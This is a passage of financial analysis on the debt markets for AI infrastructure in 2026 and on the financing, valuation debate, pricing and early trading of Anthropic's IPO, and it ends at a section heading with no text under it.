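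The result for CoreWeave is close to the probability of more than 60% in a magazine report that Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quoted on 20 October. The result is probably too high as a forecast, because sellers of swaps charge a premium above the loss they expect so that they profit from taking the risk. It also depends on the assumed recovery. At a recovery of 20%, the five-year probability drops to about 55%.

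CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff on 14 October that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company and act irrationally. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) also cites John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data firm PitchBook, as saying that investors disliked speculative borrowing that companies would later have to refinance at very high rates. CoreWeave could have this problem even if Intrator is right about demand for its computing. A company that has to replace a 10% loan with a 15% one pays 50% more interest, even if its customers pay on time.

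Investors had milder doubts about stronger companies. Dimauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that investors were buying swaps on Oracle as well as CoreWeave, and 董 notes that protection against a default by Meta had become much more expensive. Intel's record is weaker evidence about AI debt, because much of its trouble had other causes.

Data-center developers were also paying more to borrow, even on bonds with high-grade ratings. A yield of 7.2% was more than two percentage points above the yield on ten-year government bonds, roughly three times the spread for high-grade companies in general. 中财网 reported that buyers of such bonds were looking more closely at whether a project would be finished, how well its lease protected them and what collateral they could seize.

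### How lenders depend on Anthropic's payments

Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to future computing, and suppliers can use such commitments to borrow. A supplier shows lenders a contract in which Anthropic promises to pay, uses the loan to buy chips or build a data center, and repays it from Anthropic's payments. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June, though this evidently leaves out its convertible notes. Separate financing companies and partners with better credit had done the borrowing.

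One example is a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company created solely for the deal. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the company will buy AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. The chips are Google's tensor processing units, which Broadcom helps develop, and they will use about 1.5 gigawatts of power.

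Most of the money is senior debt, which the new company must repay first. This debt totals about $43.5 billion, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*), and Broadcom has promised to support the value of the equipment up to that amount. Another $18 billion is junior debt, which depends on Anthropic's lease payments. The Financial Times reported that Blackstone's funds took $9 billion of it. Anthropic had offered Blackstone a total return of more than 10%, according to Chang (2026, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*).

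If Anthropic stopped paying while all of this debt was outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, the senior lenders would receive the $30 billion and Broadcom would have to cover their remaining $13.5 billion. The junior lenders would lose everything unless they could recover money from Anthropic itself. The exact terms of Broadcom's support may change these amounts, but the junior lenders want a much higher return because they would bear losses before the senior lenders.

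Apollo and Blackstone had agreed to finance a similar $35 billion deal in June.

| | June deal | October deal |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt with Broadcom's support | Up to $29 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt | About $4.4 billion | $18 billion |
| Junior debt as a share of the total | 13% | 29% |
| Return on the junior debt | About 8.5% | More than 10% on Blackstone's part |
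| Rating of the junior debt by KBRA | BB+, stable outlook | BB+, positive outlook |

The second deal exposed lenders to about four times as much direct risk on Anthropic, and they charged more for it. If all $18 billion cost 10% instead of 8.5%, the extra interest would be $270 million a year. The comparison is rough, because Blackstone's total return may include fees. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, had become slightly more optimistic about the debt in the meantime, so the higher price probably reflects the size of the deal and investors' nervousness more than any decline in Anthropic's finances.

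Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who had warned two weeks earlier about a lack of capital for data centers, said the October deal showed that "there is capital available to finance such growth". It did, but only with Broadcom itself backing more than two-thirds of the money. Broadcom has a strong high-grade rating, and its promises in the two deals total up to $72.5 billion. The rating agency Moody's warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it did several such deals in quick succession. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a large customer just as it had to pay the lenders. The chips would also be hard to sell at a good price if other AI companies were cutting back too.

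Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic might issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to pay for the chips it leases from Broadcom. This would save cash at first but dilute existing shareholders if the notes converted.

### The expected junk rating

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, BBB− is the lowest high-grade rating. BB+ is one step lower and the highest junk rating.

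Anthropic's bankers wanted a high-grade credit rating soon after the IPO. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that bankers for both companies were pressing for one. Blackstone had told investors for several months that it expected Anthropic to get one by the end of the year.

中财网's *黑石：Anthropic在IPO后或只能获得“垃圾”评级* (2026) summarizes a 30 October Financial Times report, citing people familiar with the matter, that Blackstone had changed its forecast. Blackstone told investors in the $63 billion deal that Anthropic might not get a high-grade rating immediately after listing, and that the main agencies would probably place it near the top of the junk range. Based on guidance from the agencies, Blackstone said the rating was likely to be in the BB range or above. It declined to comment.

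The warning is fairly credible because it went against Blackstone's interest. Blackstone was working with the banks to resell the debt, and a high-grade forecast would have made that easier. The warning was still only a forecast, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch, whose ratings matter most for borrowing costs, had not formally rated Anthropic. 杨, writing on the Chinese technology site DoNews, stresses that the report doesn't show Anthropic will be unable to pay its bills.

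Two smaller agencies had already rated the junior debt as junk. KBRA rated it BB+, and Morningstar DBRS rated it BB, one step lower. KBRA had first given Anthropic a BB+ in June, when the company had provided only its revenue, adjusted operating income and a second-quarter forecast, not its free cash flow. KBRA used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The prospectus has since given the agencies much more financial information, including strong cash flow and very large commitments.

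Anthropic could get a junk rating despite being worth more than $1 trillion, because lenders don't share in the profits if it succeeds. Shareholders do, and without limit, so a good chance of enormous profits can justify a high share price. A lender who charges 8% gets 8% even if the company triples in value, and so cares mainly about the chance that it fails. Anthropic's high valuation helps lenders somewhat, because the company can sell shares to raise cash, but share prices tend to fall when a company most needs the money.

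A junk rating would raise Anthropic's borrowing costs. Many insurers and pension funds may hold little or no junk debt, so fewer lenders would compete for its bonds. On $100 billion of borrowing, each extra percentage point of interest would cost $1 billion a year, about a tenth of Anthropic's annualized adjusted operating income in the third quarter. The rating also affects Anthropic's existing $15 billion credit line, which is secured by collateral. 杨 notes that Anthropic can ask for the collateral's release only after two of the three main agencies give it a high-grade rating.

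After the IPO, investment managers still expected a BB rating for Anthropic's debt, Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reported on 23 November.

### Why lenders kept buying

Large borrowers could still issue bonds during the sell-off. Between 29 October and 5 November, a period that included two of the Nasdaq's worst days of the autumn, four companies raised $50 billion and another €15 billion for data centers and other AI infrastructure, according to Moltzen. The banks also completed the $63 billion financing for Anthropic's chips that week.

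The biggest borrowers can afford their debts far more easily than CoreWeave can. If Amazon stopped building data centers, it could repay all $63 billion of its 2026 bonds with less than five months of cash from its operations. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, said the market was having short-term trouble absorbing so many bonds, but the large cloud companies were doing well and demand for computing remained very strong.

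According to 中财网, the large cloud companies have added $365 billion of debt since late 2024, while their earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization have grown by $323 billion. If the second figure is a yearly one, the added debt equals a little more than one year of the added earnings, which is a light burden. But this measure of earnings leaves out the cost of the data centers, and the debt figure leaves out many leases. In the same article, 中财网 forecasts that the companies' combined free cash flow will reach a low of minus $200 billion in 2027 before it recovers, so they will probably have to keep borrowing.

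Bloomberg's analysts expect a group of large and small cloud companies to spend almost $4.5 trillion on AI infrastructure over the next three years. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, said that central banks were starting to see AI's demand for capital push up the neutral interest rate, the level that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. If she is right, AI companies are raising interest rates for all borrowers, including themselves.

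At the end of November the average high-grade spread was still about 70 basis points. That is low by the standards of the past two decades, although 中财网 calls it high. Oracle's spread had widened, but lenders were not treating AI as a danger to large companies in general. Anthropic falls between the two groups. It has more cash than most high-grade companies, but its rating would likely be just below theirs.

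## The sell-off after the midterm elections and the doubts about $1.5 trillion

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and voters in many places approved limits on data centers. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its largest one-day loss since April 2025. That same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that three large investors who planned to buy Anthropic's shares expected a valuation below $1.5 trillion. Anthropic could begin its roadshow as early as 10 November, so it had only a few days to decide whether to lower its price, sell fewer shares or wait.

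### From the election to the rebound

The Nasdaq 100 closed in a correction on Monday 2 November, the day before the vote, according to *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026), so investors were already nervous about AI when the results came in.

Democrats also won the governorships of some states with many data centers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) reports that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa's campaign had called for pausing data-center approvals until lawmakers adopted protections. In Ohio, governor-elect Amy Acton's campaign had backed a conditional moratorium. Most of the 41 ballot measures to slow data-center construction also passed, according to Gioino's *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026).

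Most share prices rose at first. On 4 November the Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 1,569 points, or 3%, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years, and the S&P 500 gained 1.6%. Oil fell more than 8%, and investors hoped that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president would keep each other from making sweeping changes. But shares in companies that depend on new data centers fell immediately. The power company Vistra lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, lost 13%. Nvidia fell 3%, while some of the largest technology companies rose.

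The selling spread overnight to Asia, where South Korea's main index fell 5.3% and Taiwan's 3.2%. In New York on 5 November, the Composite lost 1,421.52 points to close at 24,315, leaving it 11.9% below its October record and also in a correction. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Dow 3.4%, which left the Dow about 0.5% below its Election Day close. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to swing, jumped 62% to 26.89.

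| Company or index | Main link to AI | Change on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Designs AI chips | −17% |
| Nebius | Rents out AI computing | −15% |
| Applied Digital, Cipher Digital, IREN | Run data centers | More than −14% each |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Tracks chip companies | −12% |
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI computing | −10% |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | −9% |
| GE Vernova | Makes power equipment | −7.4% |
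| Microsoft | Builds and rents data centers | −3.6% |
| Amazon, Alphabet | Build data centers | −2.2% each |

These figures come from the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The chip index had its worst day since March 2020.

On Friday 6 November the Composite rose 1.09% and the chip index about 4.2%, according to 字母榜's *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？* (2026). The Composite regained about a fifth of the previous day's loss, and the chip index about 30%. The Composite still ended the week 3.4% lower.

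### Which index lost $2.5 trillion

Several reports put the 5 November loss at $2.5 trillion but disagree about which companies lost it. The Straits Times attributes it to the Nasdaq 100. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout* and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk*, both based on the Journal's report, attribute it to the whole Nasdaq Composite. Wallstreetcn's *AI抛售潮冲击Anthropic IPO，潜在估值预期下调至1.2万亿—1.3万亿美元* (2026) gives $2.3 trillion for the Nasdaq 100, a one-day record.

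The $2.5 trillion most likely refers to the Composite, which includes every Nasdaq 100 company and thousands of smaller ones. During the day, more than five Nasdaq shares fell for each one that rose, so the Composite's companies must have lost more in total than the Nasdaq 100's. Losses of $2.3 trillion for the Nasdaq 100 and $2.5 trillion for the Composite fit this.

However, Almazora reported during trading that the Nasdaq 100, then down 5.2%, was set to lose more than $2 trillion. The index closed down 6.4%, which at the same rate would be a loss of about $2.5 trillion. If so, the Nasdaq Composite lost somewhat more than that. The $3 trillion in Gioino's headline is for all American shares.

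### How limits on data centers could reduce AI revenue

A data center needs permission to build, a connection to the power grid and often a large supply of water. If a state or town pauses approvals, the owner has to wait longer to rent out the computing power and may already be paying for the land, the equipment and its loans.

Suppose a company borrows $5 billion at 10% for a data center that should earn $2 billion a year after running costs. A one-year pause postpones the $2 billion and adds $500 million of interest. Amazon could pay that from its other businesses, but CoreWeave might have to refinance its loans before the data center had earned anything. Chipmakers would also lose sales for a time, because customers don't need the chips until the data center is built.

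Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the new data-center capacity planned for 2028 in the United States. Total capacity would still grow, but more slowly. Melissa Brown of the investment software company SimCorp thought politicians were unlikely to stop construction completely, but said any slowdown would worry investors because expectations for AI growth had relied on building quickly.

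The damage would also take time to appear. Local authorities had already approved many data centers, said Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management, though many others still needed permits. EconoTimes points out that no new restriction took effect on 5 November, so investors were reacting to possible future policies.

Late data centers would postpone both Anthropic's computing bills and its revenue. Anthropic pays for most of its contracted computing only as suppliers deliver it. In the third quarter it took in $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that rate, $1 billion of computing that arrived a year late could delay about $1.7 billion in sales, provided customers were waiting for it.

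A slower build-out could help companies that already have computing capacity, because scarcity would support their prices, and it could reduce the risk of overbuilding. 快科技's *2万亿美元的Anthropic IPO被指取消？* (2026) cites a warning by Bill Dudley, a former senior Federal Reserve official, that spending on AI infrastructure might exceed $10 trillion and leave widespread overcapacity. Dudley calculated that the industry would need $3 trillion in annual revenue to earn an adequate return on that spending. Some analysts argued after the vote that political resistance could deflate an AI bubble without bursting it.

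### Whether the election caused the fall

Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at JonesTrading, blamed the sell-off on the election, saying Democratic wins in governors' races had made a slower data-center build-out the lasting theme. Jay Hatfield, who runs Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called the selling "a true panic" and attributed it entirely to chip shares and a possible slowdown in AI.

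Others put more weight on doubts that investors had held before the vote. Ted Parkhill, chief executive of Incline Investment Management, said the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI". He thought AI would transform the world, but that not every AI share was worth its current price. Keith Lerner, a strategist at Truist, described a "buyers' strike" in technology shares. EconoTimes concluded that market coverage had not shown that the election was the only cause.

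There was other bad news that day. Qualcomm's shares dropped 11% after its smartphone chip sales missed expectations, and two Federal Reserve officials hinted at more interest rate increases. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-center projects run by Nebius, IREN and Nscale.

The timing suggests that the election started the selling but can't explain all of it. Investors knew the results by 4 November, and shares with the most direct link to data-center construction fell that day. Amazon and Alphabet held up until the next day, when there was no comparable election news. Possible delays to some of the capacity planned for 2028 also seem too small to explain AMD's 17% fall in one session.

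Shares of CoreWeave and Nebius had been falling for weeks before 5 November. Each was already down more than 40% since 6 October, and by that day's close both had lost at least half their value. The election gave their already worried lenders a new reason to think that the income would come late.

### What large investors told the Wall Street Journal

By early November, most people treated $1.5 trillion as Anthropic's likely valuation, though the company had never announced it as a target. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Valuation Reports Range From $1.5 Trillion to $2 Trillion* (2026) had pointed out on 23 October that this figure and the higher ones came from reports of investors' discussions. Anthropic planned to list in the week of 16 November, before Thanksgiving, and investors expected it to raise up to $100 billion.

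The Journal's report of 5 November challenged both numbers. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the report, three major investors who intended to take part thought Anthropic would have to accept a lower valuation. One of them suggested it could be closer to $1 trillion, a third less than expected.

A $1 trillion valuation would have been a severe cut. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so they would have gained less than 4% in half a year, while its annualized revenue rose by more than $30 billion. Anthropic would also have been worth less than OpenAI, which received new funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation the next day.

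A prospective investor suggested that Anthropic raise about $80 billion instead of $100 billion, and thought it would still have more than $200 billion on its balance sheet afterwards. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so raising $80 billion would bring the total to about $212 billion. The Journal's higher figure for Anthropic's cash, $146.6 billion, seems to include its unused credit line.

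Selling fewer shares makes it easier to find enough buyers, but at a lower valuation, existing shareholders give up more of the company for each dollar raised. If the valuations include the new money, raising $100 billion at $1.5 trillion means selling 6.7% of the company, while raising $80 billion at $1 trillion means selling 8%.

Another investor raised the possibility of waiting until the market improved. But the Journal noted that even if technology shares recovered, institutions that had just lost money on them might not want to put a large sum into another AI company so soon.

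Some potential buyers would not assume that Anthropic needed a large price cut until they had seen its October results. A person familiar with the figures told the Journal that annualized revenue had passed $80 billion at the end of October. The amended prospectus of 2 November left October's figure blank, and Anthropic did not publish that figure until 10 November. Until then, investors were arguing about the price without the number that would show whether growth had picked up again.

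### The reports of $1.2 trillion

Reuters reported on 6 November that potential buyers doubted whether Anthropic could start its roadshow the next week, in time for a November listing, according to four people familiar with investors' discussions. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) adds that some investors now saw $1.5 trillion as the high end of expectations. They thought Anthropic might have to offer a bigger discount because they knew it needed capital, given its history of quarterly losses and its large commitments to partners. Anthropic declined to comment.

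Bloomberg, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that some potential investors were discussing valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the October briefing. The person said discussions were continuing and nobody had made a final decision. 华尔街见闻, which summarizes the Bloomberg report, also quotes several investment professionals by name.

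| Who | Valuation suggested | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Max Kettner, HSBC | Below $1 trillion | Safer for buyers |
| One investor, to the Wall Street Journal | About $1 trillion | Given after the sell-off |
| David Rainville, Sycomore Asset Management | $1.2 trillion, for example | Finding buyers should then be no problem |
| Investors described by Bloomberg's source | $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion | Still under discussion |
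| Michael Alfaro, Gallo Partners | $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion | Needed for high-quality orders; said before the sell-off |
| Stephan Kemper, BNP Paribas Wealth Management Germany | $1.5 trillion, or 10% to 15% less | AI shares had become cheaper |

Kemper's discount gives a valuation of about $1.28 trillion to $1.35 trillion, close to the ranges from Alfaro and Bloomberg's source. Kettner was more worried about trading after the IPO. He said the market didn't need a headline about a trillion-dollar IPO, and that the worst outcome would be a brief jump followed by a steep fall, as he thought had happened with SpaceX.

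The fall in the wider market explains only part of the lower figures. Investors began to discuss $1.5 trillion on 14 October, after Anthropic's briefing, and the Composite fell 8.9% between then and 5 November. The same fall would reduce $1.5 trillion to $1.37 trillion. Investors who wanted to pay $1.2 trillion were asking for a further discount of about 12%, and one who expected $1 trillion was asking for about 27%. A buyer who compared Anthropic with CoreWeave or Nebius could justify such a discount, but Anthropic had far more cash and had lost only 3% of its revenue in the third quarter.

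Some of the gap may also come from different share counts, because Anthropic's fully diluted valuation is hundreds of billions of dollars higher than its basic one.

### How much weight the reports deserve

There was little evidence that many investors objected. The Journal's report may reflect the views of three people or five, because it is unclear whether its three investors included the people who suggested a smaller sale and a delay. Reuters had four sources, who may have spoken to the same investors, and Bloomberg had one. An IPO of this size needs orders from hundreds of institutions, and those that are content with the price have little reason to talk to reporters.

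Prospective buyers also gain from a lower price. An investor who spends $1 billion gets 50% more of the company at a $1 trillion valuation than at $1.5 trillion. A press report of doubts may help bring the price down, and an anonymous source who voiced them can still place a large order the following week. Anthropic's backers, who spoke of $2 trillion or more in August, had the opposite interest. Investors quoted by name are somewhat more useful sources because readers can judge their positions, but most gave an opinion on a fair price and had not announced an order.

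Still, the doubts could be correct even though buyers benefit from a lower price. An IPO's price depends on what buyers will pay, so a large fund's refusal to buy at a $1.5 trillion valuation is evidence about demand, whatever the fund's motive. The losses of 5 November also gave funds real reasons to offer less.

One reason is that funds compare Anthropic with listed companies, a comparison that had already made OpenAI look expensive. 字母榜 explains that when AI shares become cheaper, funds may ask for a lower price or order fewer shares, even if they think as highly of Anthropic as before.

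Funds also had less money to spend. Many pay for new shares by selling old ones. To raise $100 million, a fund would need to sell one million AMD shares at $100 each. After a 17% fall, it would need to sell 1.2 million, at a price its managers might consider too low. If its clients were also withdrawing money, it would have to sell even more. With $100 billion of new shares on offer, such sales could push down the prices of the shares that investors were using to value Anthropic.

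Low estimates from several sources make it likely that demand at $1.5 trillion had weakened. The evidence for a $1 trillion valuation was much weaker, because it came from one anonymous investor in the Journal's report and from Kettner, who was describing a safe price for buyers and not the price investors would pay. Some of the estimates also predated the rebound on 6 November and the October revenue figure.

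### Delay, and the false report of a cancellation

A false rumor that Anthropic had cancelled its IPO spread on social media on 4 November, before the Journal had reported any talk of delay. 快科技 found that the account behind it was unreliable and that no authoritative outlet had carried the story. The site also said a cancellation was impossible because Wall Street would never allow it, but companies do cancel IPOs, sometimes after their banks have started taking orders.

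金融界 reported that the official account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI business, also denied the rumor. A chatbot's reply is poor evidence by itself, but anyone could check the facts in it. Anthropic had published its S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, and had not asked to withdraw it.

Delay was a more serious possibility. Bets on the prediction market Kalshi implied that the chance of Anthropic completing its IPO in 2026 had fallen from almost 90% before the election to less than 60%. Anthropic had enough money to wait, because its cash and short-term investments were almost twice the payments due within a year under its computing and other commitments. A delay would also have given it time to publish another quarter of results.

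The main argument against waiting was that the market might get worse. Condon (2026), in *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount*, points out that volatile prices may be a reason to sell sooner, in case they signal that a bubble is about to burst. Nearly 400 companies went public in the United States in 2021, but only 71 did the next year, when investors feared a recession. Borrowing, the other way to raise money, had also become more expensive.

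Delaying the IPO could also have harmed Anthropic's suppliers. They rely on its payments to repay their own loans, so their lenders might have taken a postponement as a warning. Reuters reported that a delay would probably increase concern about the health of the AI industry. Alexandre Baradez, an analyst at the broker IG, said that the sell-off was a risk for the IPO, but that it might be better to enter the market after prices had come down.

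Anthropic could also take a middle course by starting with a modest price and a small number of shares, then increasing both if orders were strong. The chipmaker Cerebras and the design software company Figma had both done this and sold more shares than first planned. Their shares have since fallen below their IPO prices, so strong orders during a roadshow do not guarantee later gains.

The Journal reported that Anthropic's executives and advisers would meet in the following days to assess their options. By late on Monday 9 November, they had evidently decided to go ahead. Anthropic sent its banks terms for a sale of 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, then told them that the pricing information was inaccurate, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026). Anthropic had retracted only the figures, not the sale, and it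 published corrected terms the next day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) gives the top valuation under those terms as $1.02 trillion.

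## How the shares were priced and how they have traded since

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, counting all potential shares. Eight days later it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest IPO on record. The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, but closed that day just above $97 and the next day at $88.30. On 3 December they set a record of $123.18.

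### The terms of 10 November

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) gives the share count and price range from Anthropic's amended prospectus. At $78 a share, the sale would have raised $64.4 billion. Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Nvidia and other technology companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) reports that Nvidia's part was about $10 billion and gives the $1.4 trillion valuation.

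Axios called the offer a disappointment on 11 November, in *The AI industry's week from hell*. The top of the range was below the $1.5 trillion most people had expected before the sell-off after the midterm elections, and far below the $2 trillion Anthropic's bankers had suggested in the summer. The sale also looked smaller than SpaceX's, which had raised $75 billion. Some reports still said it could be the largest ever, which was true at these terms only with the private sale included, for a total of $90.4 billion.

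### Why the same offer was worth $1 trillion or $1.4 trillion

Other reports put the top of the same offer at $1.02 trillion. The difference comes entirely from the number of shares counted.

At $78 a share, $1.02 trillion equals about 13.1 billion shares, the number that would exist right after the offering, and $1.4 trillion equals about 17.9 billion. The extra 4.8 billion or so may still come from options, stock awards and convertible notes.

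The final prospectus supports the lower count. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists 7.73 billion Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, and 5.64 billion Class N shares, for a total of about 13.4 billion. This is slightly more than 13.1 billion because Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned.

| Share price | Basic valuation | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|
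| $78, top of the range on 10 November | $1.02 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| $83, IPO price on 18 November | $1.11 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade on 19 November | $1.49 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| $119.68, early afternoon on 3 December | $1.60 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

By 18 November, Anthropic's price per share had risen 6.4% from the top of the range. The valuations of $1.02 trillion on 10 November and $1.5 trillion on 18 November could easily be misread as a rise of almost half in eight days.

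Data sites are a third source of error. During the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed 7.58 billion shares, a price of $96 and a market value of $1.27 trillion. Multiplying the share count by the price gives only $728 billion, because the share count covered Class A alone, while the market value also included Class N.

The fully diluted valuation is better for judging what a buyer gets. An investor with 1% of the 13.4 billion existing shares would own about 0.74% of the company if all the potential shares were issued. This valuation somewhat overstates the cost, because employees have to pay Anthropic to exercise their options.

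The $1.5 trillion valuation, which counts all potential shares, is the better figure to compare with the $965 billion valuation from May, since private funding rounds normally count them too. The IPO and the private sale brought Anthropic about $118 billion in new money. Without that money, the valuation comes to about $1.38 trillion, so the company's value had risen by a little over 40% in half a year.

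### What changed between 10 and 18 November

By 12 November, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, Bloomberg reported. EconoTimes wrote the same day that the underwriters were considering a valuation of $1.5 trillion or more. *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (Dina, 2026) put orders at nearly seven times supply on 16 November.

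Several investors each ordered $10 billion or more, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026), citing Bloomberg. When the banks stopped taking orders at 4 p.m. on 17 November, the total was nearly $500 billion, almost eight times the original maximum size of the offering and about six times its final size.

Real demand was much lower than the nearly $500 billion in orders. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* that such orders are nonbinding and that investors pad them. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to receive a sixth of its order has good reason to ask for $600 million. If every fund did this, $500 billion of orders would represent only about $83 billion of real demand, barely enough for the $81.3 billion sale. The order book therefore shows that Anthropic could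 sell the shares at $83 a share, but gives little indication of how many more it could have sold.

On 10 November, Anthropic had also given investors a new reason to buy by publishing its October run rate of $81 billion. The price range of $70 to $78 probably helped demand too, because it was lower than many funds had expected a month earlier.

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the IPO shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is up to 196 million of the 980 million shares sold, worth up to $16.3 billion at the IPO price. Individuals can't bargain over the price the way a large fund can, so reserving shares for them probably weakened the bargaining position of funds that wanted a discount.

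### The purchases promised in advance

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in the private sale, which did not depend on the order book. They paid the same price as everyone else. The dollar amount stayed the same when that price rose from $78 to $83, so they received 313 million shares instead of about 333 million.

Because of these purchases, Anthropic could count on $26 billion even if the market fell again, so other investors in the IPO had less reason to worry that the company would soon need to sell more shares.

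The seven buyers' purchases are weaker evidence that $83 was a fair price, because all seven make chips or sell computing and so benefit when Anthropic spends more. Anthropic owes Google and Microsoft alone at least $166 billion under contracts for cloud services. Part of what these companies invested is likely to come back to them as revenue, which a pension fund can't expect. Google was also protecting its existing stake of almost 14% in Anthropic. Amazon, which owned nearly 15%, did not take part.

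### Nvidia's results

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, about twice as much as a year earlier. It was the company's first report since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Strong chip sales meant that Nvidia's customers were still building data centers, something investors had doubted since the October sell-off.

The timing makes it difficult to credit Nvidia's results for Anthropic's higher price. Anthropic's banks stopped taking orders at 4 p.m., when the stock market closes, and Nvidia normally reports after that. Investors had therefore almost certainly placed their orders before they saw the results, and Anthropic had already told them to expect a price at the top of the range or above. The results may have made the banks more comfortable with $83 when they set the price the next day. A bad report could have had a larger effect, because investors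 can withdraw their orders until the sale is final.

### How the $81.3 billion is made up

Anthropic raised more than its earlier maximum because it sold 19% more shares and increased the price per share. The additional shares account for most of the difference.

| Part of the sale | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum on 10 November | 825 million × $78 | $64.4 billion |
| Additional shares | 155 million × $78 | $12.1 billion |
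| Higher price | 980 million × $5 | $4.9 billion |
| **Sold on 18 November** | 980 million × $83 | **$81.3 billion** |
| Underwriters' extra shares | 147 million × $83 | $12.2 billion |
| **Whole IPO** | 1,127 million × $83 | **$93.5 billion** |
| Private sale | 313 million × $83 | $26.0 billion |
| **IPO and private sale** | 1,440 million × $83 | **$119.5 billion** |

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares, including 23.6 million from existing holders. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders sold nearly 3.4 million shares. Those sales account for all 23.6 million, so the founders appear to have been the only sellers besides the company. Each received about $280 million before fees.

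In its second statement, on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the underwriters had bought all 147 million extra shares available to them. Anthropic itself raised about $117.6 billion before fees from the IPO and the private sale. Added to the $131.9 billion it held at the end of September, that makes almost $250 billion, not counting what it had earned and spent since then.

News reports gave several totals for the deal, and some are not comparable with SpaceX's. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives $107.3 billion, which adds the private sale to the $81.3 billion from the IPO. SpaceX's $75 billion counts only the IPO shares, without the underwriters' extra ones, so comparing the two figures greatly overstates Anthropic's lead. Anthropic still holds the record when the totals are counted the same way. It raised 8% more than SpaceX without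 the underwriters' extra shares ($81.3 billion against $75 billion) and 9% more with them ($93.5 billion against about $86 billion).

### What the underwriters' extra shares did

The banks sold investors 1,127 million shares at the start, 147 million more than the base offering. They could then buy the extra shares either from Anthropic at the IPO price or on the exchange.

If the market price drops below $83, the banks buy shares on the exchange because it is cheaper, and their purchases help hold the price up. If it stays above $83, they buy from the company. At the first day's close of about $97, buying 147 million shares on the exchange would have cost around $2 billion more than buying them from Anthropic, so the banks bought from Anthropic. We can infer little more from their choice than that the shares traded above $83 in the first two days.

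The choice had a downside for shareholders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) explains that the banks no longer needed to buy shares on the exchange to cover the extra allotment. The option to take that allotment is called a "greenshoe". The banks had 30 days to use it and did so within two, so a later fall below $83 would not prompt those purchases.

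### The first day of trading

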